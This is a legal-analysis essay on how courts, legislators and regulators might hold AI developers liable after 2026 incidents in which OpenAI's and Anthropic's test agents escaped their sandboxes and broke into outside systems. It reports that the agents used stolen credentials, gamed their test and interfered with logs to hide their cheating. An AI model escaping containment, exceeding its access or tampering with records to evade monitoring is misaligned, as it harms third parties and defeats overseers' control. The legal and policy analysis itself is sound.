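A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is not seeking damages but wants a court order barring the company and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. LASST does not own any of the computers involved. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's anti-hacking act. LASST says it lost money because it had to divert staff to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

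LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that stops the developer of an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm on its own. But the state's anti-hacking act applies to people who knowingly access a computer, and AB 316 does not prevent OpenAI from arguing that nobody there knew about the access.

The states had begun their own inquiries in August. In a letter, 15 attorneys general, including Florida's James Uthmeier, told OpenAI to stop such tests and preserve 11 categories of evidence, including internal investigations and any notes in which agents explained how to escape. They said the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama sent a subpoena later that month. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had also sent one, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion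 to a for-profit structure. The "DOJ" in the headline is Delaware's Department of Justice, not the federal one.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told his office there had been more than 80. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

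MLex (2026) reported doubts about whether consumer-protection law fits an internal test of a model that nobody could buy. The public nuisance claim is one way around this problem, because it depends on danger to the community and not on a sale. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more. Bonta's office can also prosecute crimes, as it did in the Backpage case, but it chose a civil suit here.

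Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in October how they test and contain their models. These would be administrative cases under the AI Act, not prosecutions. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument is stronger for OpenAI's internal model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was already on sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission would have to argue that this includes a test that reached the real world by accident.

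### Whether federal prosecutors will act

No federal charges over these intrusions are publicly known. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), but a senator cannot bring criminal charges. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a CFAA charge, so their deadline for the Hugging Face attack is July 2031.

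On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions using AI agents to take information that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, which is not an obviously criminal purpose, but they also used stolen credentials to break into further systems.

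Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot create a crime or remove an element from one. The order therefore does not make intentional access any easier to prove than it was on 1 June.

The Department's policies support the same conclusion. Under its 2022 policy on hacking cases, prosecutors should charge someone with unauthorised access only if that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The policy also protects good-faith security research, but OpenAI would have trouble using that protection because it covers people who test a computer to find and fix its flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI was not trying to fix anything at Hugging Face.

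If prosecutors did find evidence of intent, several factors they weigh for companies would favour a charge. The agents took credentials from a company that many other developers depend on, and the attack was part of a pattern. Constantin reports that LASST's complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and attacks on Australian government websites. California says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information".

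Other facts weigh against prosecution. OpenAI published a long technical report, let outside researchers investigate, and it shut down the model mainly responsible. OpenAI would probably get only limited credit for coming forward, because Hugging Face had already told the FBI and the public. Anthropic has a better claim to that credit because it found its first three incidents itself and began notifying the victims within four days of starting its review. The state lawsuits and the likely European investigations also make it easier for federal prosecutors to conclude that civil remedies are enough.

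For now, the case against bringing criminal charges looks much stronger, mainly because there is no public evidence that any person intended the access. That could change if messages emerge in the civil suits showing that staff watched an attack and let it continue. Prosecutors might also find it simpler to bring a case over what a company later told the government, as they did with Cruise's crash report. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 of more than 80 incidents, but this is not yet comparable because OpenAI itself gave the attorney general the higher figure. If a manager knowingly gave federal investigators a false number, prosecutors could charge that as a false statement.

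## New offences for AI developers: laws and proposals, 2025 and 2026

Under existing law, prosecutors can seldom convict a developer unless they find someone there who intended the harm or knew it was likely. Legislators can avoid this difficulty by creating offences that punish developers' own conduct, such as building a certain tool or releasing a chatbot the developer knows to be dangerous. Britain enacted an offence of this kind in 2026, and Congress considered two. Tennessee considered one with a minimum sentence of 15 years in prison, but ordered a study instead.

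| | Forbidden act | State of mind | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Crime and Policing Act, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images | None stated, but suppliers and possessors have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was | Up to five years in prison, a fine, or both | Enacted, but not known to be in force |
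| GUARD Act (US) | Offering the public a chatbot that involves minors in sexual conduct or urges them towards suicide, self-harm or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence | Approved by a Senate committee, not known to have passed the Senate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Failing to take reasonable safeguards against hacking by an agent | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability under the CFAA | Introduced, not known to have passed either house |
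| Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI to encourage suicide or to do any of seven other things | Knowledge | 15 to 60 years in prison | Became a study, so no offence exists |

### Britain's ban on tools made for child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers programs, electronic files and online services. Anyone who adapts a freely available image model by retraining it on abuse pictures commits the offence, as does anyone who passes on the resulting file. Prosecutors do not have to show that anybody used the tool to create an image. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or knowingly ignored it is also guilty.

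The offence covers only tools made or adapted "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. An ordinary image generator probably falls outside that wording, even if its developer knows that a few users will misuse it. The offence therefore seems unlikely to apply to Grok unless somebody has adapted it to make such images.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, but the offence in section 72 did not take effect then. As of July, the official text still gave no start date for it. Once in force, the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

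### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and it has sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

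Prosecutors would face a problem over a death like Adam Raine's, because no employee is known to have read his conversations as they happened. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), in Hawley's text for the committee, would solve this by making it enough that the company knew, or recklessly disregarded, how its chatbot behaves with minors in general. Suppose testers pose as suicidal 15-year-olds in 1,000 conversations, and the chatbot encourages suicide in 12 of them. If managers read that result and launched the chatbot anyway, the company could be guilty before any real child had died.

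The penalty is surprisingly light, with no prison term and a maximum fine of $250,000. Federal law classes an offence without a prison term as an infraction, the lowest category. The same bill sets the same maximum for the civil penalty for failing to check users' ages, but the criminal charge would take more work because the government would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction, however, could hurt the company's reputation and its chances of winning government contracts.

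### How Tennessee's felony became a study

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. It also covered training AI for other conduct, including giving emotional support, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Read literally, the bill could have made training a voice assistant to sound human as serious a crime as training a chatbot to encourage suicide. It would also have let injured people claim $150,000 without proving the size of their loss, and let a judge shut the AI down until the company had retrained it.

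The knowledge requirement would have made even the provision on suicide hard to use. A prosecutor would have had to show that the developer knew it was training the chatbot to encourage suicide. Developers usually train chatbots to be agreeable and engaging, not to encourage suicide, but some chatbots then do so.

Legislators replaced the whole bill in April 2026. As enacted, it only requires a state research commission, TACIR, to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026). TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) says the commission will examine how the risks arise and which ways of reducing them are feasible. Only one chatbot bill passed that session without being turned into a study, and it bans chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals.

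The state's senators also rejected a narrower offence. LegiList's *SB 1815* (2026) describes a bill on "coercive suicide" that would have covered the owner of an AI system if a person told the system they intended to attempt suicide and it then urged them to do so soon. The owner would have been guilty if it should have known the system could do this and negligently let the person use it. This offence fits the facts alleged in *Raine* much better than SB 1493 does. On 9 March the Senate removed the part on AI and passed the rest, which applies to people who encourage a suicide.

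### A hacking offence that does not need intent

After the July break-ins, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed changing the CFAA. Hawley announced the plan on 29 September, the day before a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The two had introduced the bill by 1 October, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

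*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, outlines the bill's terms. A developer would be criminally as well as civilly liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator (whoever puts the agent to work) would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Both the Justice Department and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

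At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. The bill removes this obstacle for developers. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. On those facts, the only real dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable.

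### Treating an AI system like an employee

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, to change how courts attribute crimes to companies. Courts have assumed since the New York Central case that a company acts only through people. Diamantis considers this view obsolete. He argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's, just as an employee's does. A court could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

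Suppose a lender's AI agent falsely tells 5,000 borrowers that a loan has no fees. One such message could be a glitch, but 5,000 that all favour the lender look like fraud. Under the present rule, prosecutors would have to find a manager who knew about the messages, whereas Diamantis would let them rely on the messages themselves.

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer, calls this an "elegant repair" but has three objections. A company's precautions would not affect whether it was guilty. Patterns of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. And prosecutors would still have to fit what the AI did into the definition of an existing crime. The objection about precautions is weaker in practice, because federal prosecutors already consider them when deciding whether to charge a company, though a company cannot require them to.

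Diamantis's two conditions, control and benefit, would also be hard to apply to the July intrusions. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandbox and were spoiling the test they had been given, so OpenAI could argue that it neither controlled them nor benefited. A court would have to stretch both conditions to reject that argument, but accepting it would reward the company for losing control, which can hardly be the aim of the rule.

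### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would instead create an offence that a company commits by failing to prevent its AI from causing harm. The model is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025. Suppose a salesman at a large manufacturer lies about a machine's safety record to win an order. If that is fraud and he meant it to benefit the manufacturer, the manufacturer is guilty too, even if no senior manager knew. The company can avoid conviction only by proving, to the civil standard, that its procedures for preventing fraud, such as training and checks, were reasonable. Parliament had already created similar offences for bribery and tax evasion.

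Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases to show that American law can accommodate this approach. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company that repackaged other firms' medicines had shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction although there was no proof that he knew about the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found more when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to correct the problem, but accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a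 defence.

These cases offer limited support because they involved individual officers and laws on food and medicine, and Park's punishment was a $250 fine. A closer precedent, which Slabe also cites, is the crime of willfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. But that crime requires proof of willfulness, and Slabe's offence would not.

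Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove two things beyond a reasonable doubt:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute.
- The defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe argues for placing the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence.

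The offence goes further than its British model, section 199, which requires a human to have committed fraud. Slabe requires no underlying crime. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, but the harm alone would put a company at risk of conviction.

In the United States, the shift in the burden of proof could lead to a constitutional challenge. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, but legislators can leave some defences for the accused to prove. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a man charged with murder to prove that he acted under extreme emotional disturbance. Slabe's defence might survive on the same reasoning. But Slabe describes the offence as, in substance, negligence with the burden reversed, so a judge could decide that the prosecution must prove the negligence.

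The reversal also changes who gets convicted. Suppose the evidence leaves a 45% chance that a company's precautions were reasonable. Under ordinary criminal rules, that is easily a reasonable doubt, so the jury should acquit. Under Slabe's rule, the company has failed to prove its defence, so the jury should convict. In a hundred cases like this, about 45 of the convicted companies would have taken reasonable precautions.

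### Slabe's offence applied to the July 2026 intrusions

The July break-ins are a good test of how Slabe's proposal would work, although Congress could not apply a new offence to them because the Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was legal at the time. The second element would be easy to prove, because OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models and were using them, and use in testing counts. Prosecutors would therefore avoid the doubts about whether consumer-protection law and the EU's AI Act cover internal tests.

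The first element depends on the threshold, which Slabe leaves open. If Congress chose $5,000, as in most civil claims under the CFAA, Hugging Face's repair costs would probably be enough, but minor incidents would also end up in the criminal courts. If it borrowed California's definition of a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, neither company would come close to meeting it, and the offence would exclude the near-misses that prompted Slabe's proposal.

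OpenAI would argue in its defence that it had isolated the agents and repaired its download service before resuming the test. A jury would weigh that against the warnings of May and June and the scale of the test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. He also said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. This concealment makes OpenAI's failure to notice more understandable, though a company running 10,000 skilled hacking agents can reasonably be expected to watch them closely.

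OpenAI would probably lose this argument, because it would have the burden of proof and had several chances to stop. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the jury would consider much the same question about safeguards. But the prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they were inadequate, so OpenAI might well win on the same evidence.

Anthropic's defence looks weaker on precautions, even though the harm in its incidents seems to have been smaller. It told its models that they had no internet access when they did, which it could have checked in a few minutes. Its later search of its own records might earn it a lower penalty but would not help much with the defence, which concerns what the company did to prevent the harm.

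### Convicting the AI itself

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, has argued that if an AI system meets every requirement of a crime, a court can convict the system as it would a company. The legal scholar Ying Hu would limit criminal liability to robots that make moral decisions of some complexity, can communicate those decisions to people, and are allowed to act without immediate human supervision.

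*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) examines the idea in detail. It begins with a Swiss art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online marketplace. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the police seized it along with its purchases. People had set that program up and could have been held responsible for it. Abbott and Sarch focus more on "Hard AI Crimes", where nobody behind the system is criminally to blame or no one can fairly trace its behaviour to particular people. The July intrusions may be an example.

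Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified, although they make a serious case for it. A conviction could publicly condemn the harm, and the prospect of losing a valuable system could make developers and owners more careful. The criminal law also already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own either. But punishing AI would require radical changes to the law, could cause confusion about what guilt means, and might lead to claims that AI systems deserve other legal rights. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

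Sentencing a model also seems unlikely to achieve much. Courts could order a company to retrain a model or switch it off, but OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack without any conviction. A trial of the model might even benefit the developer if the public blamed the software instead of the company.

### The case for relying on civil law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for the harm their AI causes, however careful they were. Slabe, who is sympathetic to this, explains that Weil puts frontier AI in the same legal category as keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes, its keeper pays for the injuries even if the cage was a good one. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and would not need the warnings of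 May and June. Ohm also urged senators to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

Congress is considering less sweeping civil proposals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* describes a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private plaintiffs and attorneys general sue. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face is such a third party because it was not using the agents that attacked it.

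A rule that makes developers pay for all the harm they cause already gives them a good reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of damage, and a $2 million test would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. The test reduces the expected damage by $4 million, so a developer that has to pay for accidents will run it. The remaining 1% risk costs the developer $1 million on average, which is worth accepting for a project that earns $15 million.

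Now suppose the company would also be convicted after any accident, and a conviction would cost it $2 billion in lost contracts. Even with the test, the 1% risk now costs the company another $20 million on average, and it abandons a project whose benefits far exceed its dangers. This is one reason Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, though not strict civil liability. Slabe contrasts AI with the transport of nuclear waste, which serves a single purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it. A defence of having taken reasonable precautions would remove most of the $20 million if the company could count on proving it.

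Slabe also argues that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the message a conviction is supposed to send. The Supreme Court has largely limited crimes without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A milder form of Slabe's objection applies to the offence Slabe proposes, because some careful companies would be unable to prove they had been careful.

The best argument against relying only on civil law is that victims may not sue. Weil's rule would not threaten OpenAI if Hugging Face preferred to keep a valuable business partner. A prosecutor does not need the victim's agreement, but neither does an attorney general bringing a civil suit, and California's suit over the same attack seeks an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Slabe points out that a criminal court can also withdraw a model or put a company on supervised probation, but a civil injunction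 can achieve much of that. A prosecution mainly adds public condemnation, which matters more to people who see the break-ins as wrongs than to those who see them as costly accidents.

Criminal liability could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that many incidents may never become public. Slabe cites a *Lawfare* analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, according to which the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found its own intrusions by searching its test records. If each discovery could have led to a prosecution, the company's lawyers might have advised against searching.

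Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring reports and giving lighter treatment to companies that come forward. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would require incident reports and independent audits. A legislature that adopted Slabe's offence could also count regular searches of test records as part of due diligence, so a company that never searched them would find it harder to prove its defence.

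There is little evidence yet of how AI companies would react. Civil investigations can also give people a reason to hide things, as Joe Sullivan did when Uber faced only an FTC investigation.

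## What the split means for a frontier AI company at the end of 2026

Until Congress creates new offences for AI developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to plan around the existing rules. Civil claims are usually the bigger financial threat to them. Most of the damage from a criminal conviction would not be financial, and some of it would fall on individual managers.

### How large a criminal fine can be

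Section 3571 of Title 18 of the US Code sets the maximum fine for most federal crimes. According to the text on FindLaw, the usual limit for a company is $500,000 for a felony or a misdemeanour that results in a death, $200,000 for other serious misdemeanours, and $10,000 for the least serious offences. A person faces up to $250,000 for a felony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*. These limits apply to each count.

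A court can impose a higher fine if the law that creates the offence allows it, or if the crime made or cost somebody a lot of money. In the second case, the maximum is twice the gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is larger. The Department of Justice's manual on tax crimes (2024) quotes an exception for cases where this method would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. Prosecutors must also prove the amount to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), where a judge, rather than the jury, had determined how many days a gas company illegally stored mercury.

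The maximum fine based on loss is twice the victims' financial loss, which is more than ordinary compensation if the harm is purely financial. But civil claims can cover much more than financial loss. If *L* is the financial loss, *N* is the damages for things without a price, such as grief, and *P* is any punitive damages, the civil bill is *L* + *N* + *P*. This is larger than the maximum fine of 2*L* whenever *N* + *P* is greater than *L*.

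Suppose a company lies to a federal agency about a chatbot's test results. The chatbot stays on sale, and 20 people die after following its advice. Each family loses $400,000 in income and funeral costs, so *L* is $8 million and the maximum fine on one count is $16 million. If the families settle for $10 million each, the company pays them $200 million. In copyright cases, the owners don't have to prove any loss, which is how the *Bartz* settlement could exceed the likely maximum fine.

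A fine based on the company's gain could be much larger. If the lie let the company launch a product early and earn an extra $400 million, the maximum would be twice that, or $800 million. But prosecutors would have to prove how much of the money came from the crime, which is difficult. Federal prosecutors sought a $562 million fine from the utility PG&E over a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010. They alleged that PG&E had gained $281 million by breaking safety rules, but they dropped this claim while the jury was deliberating. The jury convicted PG&E on six counts, and the judge fined it $3 million, or $500,000 for each. California's utility regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty.

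Judges use the advisory federal sentencing guidelines to choose a fine below the maximum. For fraud, hacking and many other crimes, they start from the largest of the gain, the loss and a figure in a table, then multiply it according to how blameworthy the company was. According to IADC's *Sentencing of Organizations*, the fine rises if the company was involved in or tolerated the crime, had earlier offences, violated an order or obstructed justice. It falls if the company had an effective compliance programme, reported itself, cooperated or accepted responsibility.

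These factors greatly change the recommended fine. For a hacking crime that caused a loss of $10 million, the guideline range would be $500,000 to $2 million if the company reported itself promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility. If a company with more than 5,000 employees obstructed the investigation and its senior managers took part in the crime, the range would be $20 million to $40 million, although the limit of twice the loss would cap the fine on one count at $20 million.

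None of these sums would strain a leading developer's finances. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Even the $800 million fine would be 0.6% of that.

### What a conviction adds to the fine

A manager can go to prison as punishment only if convicted of a crime. A judge in a civil case can jail people who defy a court order, but has to release them once they obey. A company can often pay a manager's legal costs and sometimes the fine, but the manager has to serve any prison sentence personally.

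A company convicted of a felony can get up to five years' probation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2001) recommends probation when a company needs supervision to make it pay what it owes or change how it works. A judge can require a compliance programme and appoint outside experts to check it. PG&E got five years. Judge William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, took over its supervision. After a series of wildfires, he barred the company from paying dividends until it complied with tree-trimming rules. But during the probation PG&E pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over another fire, and when the five years ended Alsup called it a "continuing menace to California". A judge supervising an AI developer would have similar powers, but would probably find it even harder to tell whether the company had become safer.

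A conviction also makes civil suits easier for plaintiffs to win. A company generally cannot deny in a later suit what a jury has already found beyond a reasonable doubt. An acquittal does not protect the company from civil suits, because the civil standard of proof is lower. A conviction with a $500,000 fine could therefore lead to a very expensive series of settlements.

Federal agencies can bar a convicted company from new contracts, usually for up to three years. They can also bar a company after a civil judgment for fraud, or if they find for themselves that it more likely than not committed serious misconduct. An indictment alone is enough for a temporary suspension.

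Anthropic has lost federal business without being accused of any crime. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company had refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

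### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026. The risks take up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists familiar legal threats, including claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law, which could arise from what Claude writes, what its agents do or how customers use it. Anthropic adds that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which could affect how much the company has to pay. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI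 Agents*, Anthropic expects claims over autonomous agents to be especially unpredictable, partly because its contracts may not protect it.

Anthropic also disclosed that the FTC had sent it a civil investigative demand in October covering privacy, consumer protection and product safety. The company warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

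All of these threats are civil or administrative. Press coverage of the filing mentions no criminal charge against Anthropic or criminal investigation of it. SEC rules require a company to disclose important legal proceedings, including any it knows the government is planning, but courts have generally not treated an investigation alone as a proceeding. The coverage is therefore good evidence that Anthropic faces no charges, but weaker evidence that no prosecutor is investigating it.

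The prospectus itself could lead to a case. Investors can sue a company over an important false statement in its prospectus, even if everyone at the company believed it. If someone made the false statement willfully, prosecutors can seek up to five years in prison. A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let an investor lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

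Anthropic's prospectus describes actual failures. Almazora reports that four models got out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic blamed an error in testing with an outside partner and said it had notified everyone affected. As with the Hugging Face attack, a prosecutor would want to know whether anyone was watching during those hours.

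Other passages are too general to prove what anyone knew about a particular danger. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) cites a warning that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. An injured person could still quote this to show that harm was foreseeable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning that delaying releases for more testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. That warning could help show a motive for hurrying.

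The passage on copyright is more useful to the defence. According to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), Anthropic wrote that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, and that it believed in good faith that it was acting lawfully. Such a belief is a defence to criminal copyright infringement if a jury accepts it as sincere.

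Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a prospectus to the SEC. OpenAI is not known to have published the document by early December. It must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and readers can then see how the company describes Florida's criminal investigation.

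### What insurance pays for

A developer normally needs several kinds of insurance. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage. Errors and omissions policies cover customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service. Directors' and officers' policies cover managers who are sued over their decisions.

These policies do not normally pay criminal fines. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages or to cover harm that the policyholder caused deliberately, though they can cover negligence. A family suing a small developer therefore has a reason to prove only negligence. If the jury finds that the developer meant to cause harm, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the developer may not have the money to pay the judgment itself.

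Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude fraud and deliberate crimes, but only after a final judgment. Until then, the insurer pays for a manager's lawyers, who can cost millions of dollars in a long criminal case. After a guilty plea or a conviction, the insurer can stop paying and may demand its money back. A civil settlement in which the manager admits nothing normally doesn't end the coverage, which is another reason to settle.

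Insurers have become warier of AI. Since January 2026, the standard general liability wording that many American insurers use has included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Anthropic's prospectus, which Nolan quotes, warns that a catastrophe could cause more harm than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. For ordinary lawsuits, insurance matters much less to a company with $131 billion than to a start-up that a single verdict could bankrupt.

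### When civil and criminal cases run at once

In Florida, OpenAI faces lawsuits by victims, a lawsuit by the state and a criminal investigation, all partly about the same shooting. The company's interests may differ from its employees' because the employees can refuse to incriminate themselves and the company cannot.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the president of two small companies had to hand over the companies' records even though they might incriminate him. If a company's lawyers interview an engineer during an internal investigation, the company decides whether the interview stays confidential and can give the notes to prosecutors. It often has good reason to do so, because the Justice Department gives credit for cooperation to companies that identify the individuals involved.

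Employees' refusal to testify can also hurt their employer. New York City sued Brink's, whose employees had stolen coins they collected from the city's parking meters. Several employees refused to answer questions, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the jury could hold their silence against Brink's. The same could happen to an AI company if the engineers who ran a disastrous test all refused to testify.

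Prosecutors can get evidence from civil cases more easily than civil litigants can get it from prosecutors, because grand jury proceedings are secret. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a court order to see grand jury material. A family suing an AI company may therefore not learn what prosecutors found until a criminal trial, if there is one.

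A defendant can ask the judge to pause the civil case until the criminal one is over. Federal judges in California weigh how much testifying would endanger the defendant's right to silence against how much delay would harm the plaintiff. They also consider the interests of the court, other people and the public. They are much more likely to grant a pause after an indictment than during an investigation. Florida is not known to have charged anyone at OpenAI, so a pause would be hard to get in OpenAI's case. A company has a weaker argument than its managers because it has no right to silence, but it can argue that it can't defend itself while its main witnesses refuse to speak. Prosecutors also sometimes ask for a pause, to stop defendants from using civil discovery to question government witnesses early.

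### One memo in three cases

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a new model can hack. The head of testing sends the chief executive a memo proposing to run the test with reduced safeguards, and the chief executive signs it. During the test, the agents escape onto the internet and damage a hospital's pharmacy records. A patient receives the wrong dose and dies. Each part of the memo could help either side:

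| What the memo records | How it shows care | How it shows knowledge of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards will be off, because the test would otherwise measure them and not the model's skill | The company was trying to find out how dangerous the model was | The company deliberately made the model more dangerous |
| Agents escaped from an earlier test, and engineers have closed the route they used | The company repaired a known fault | The managers knew that agents could escape |
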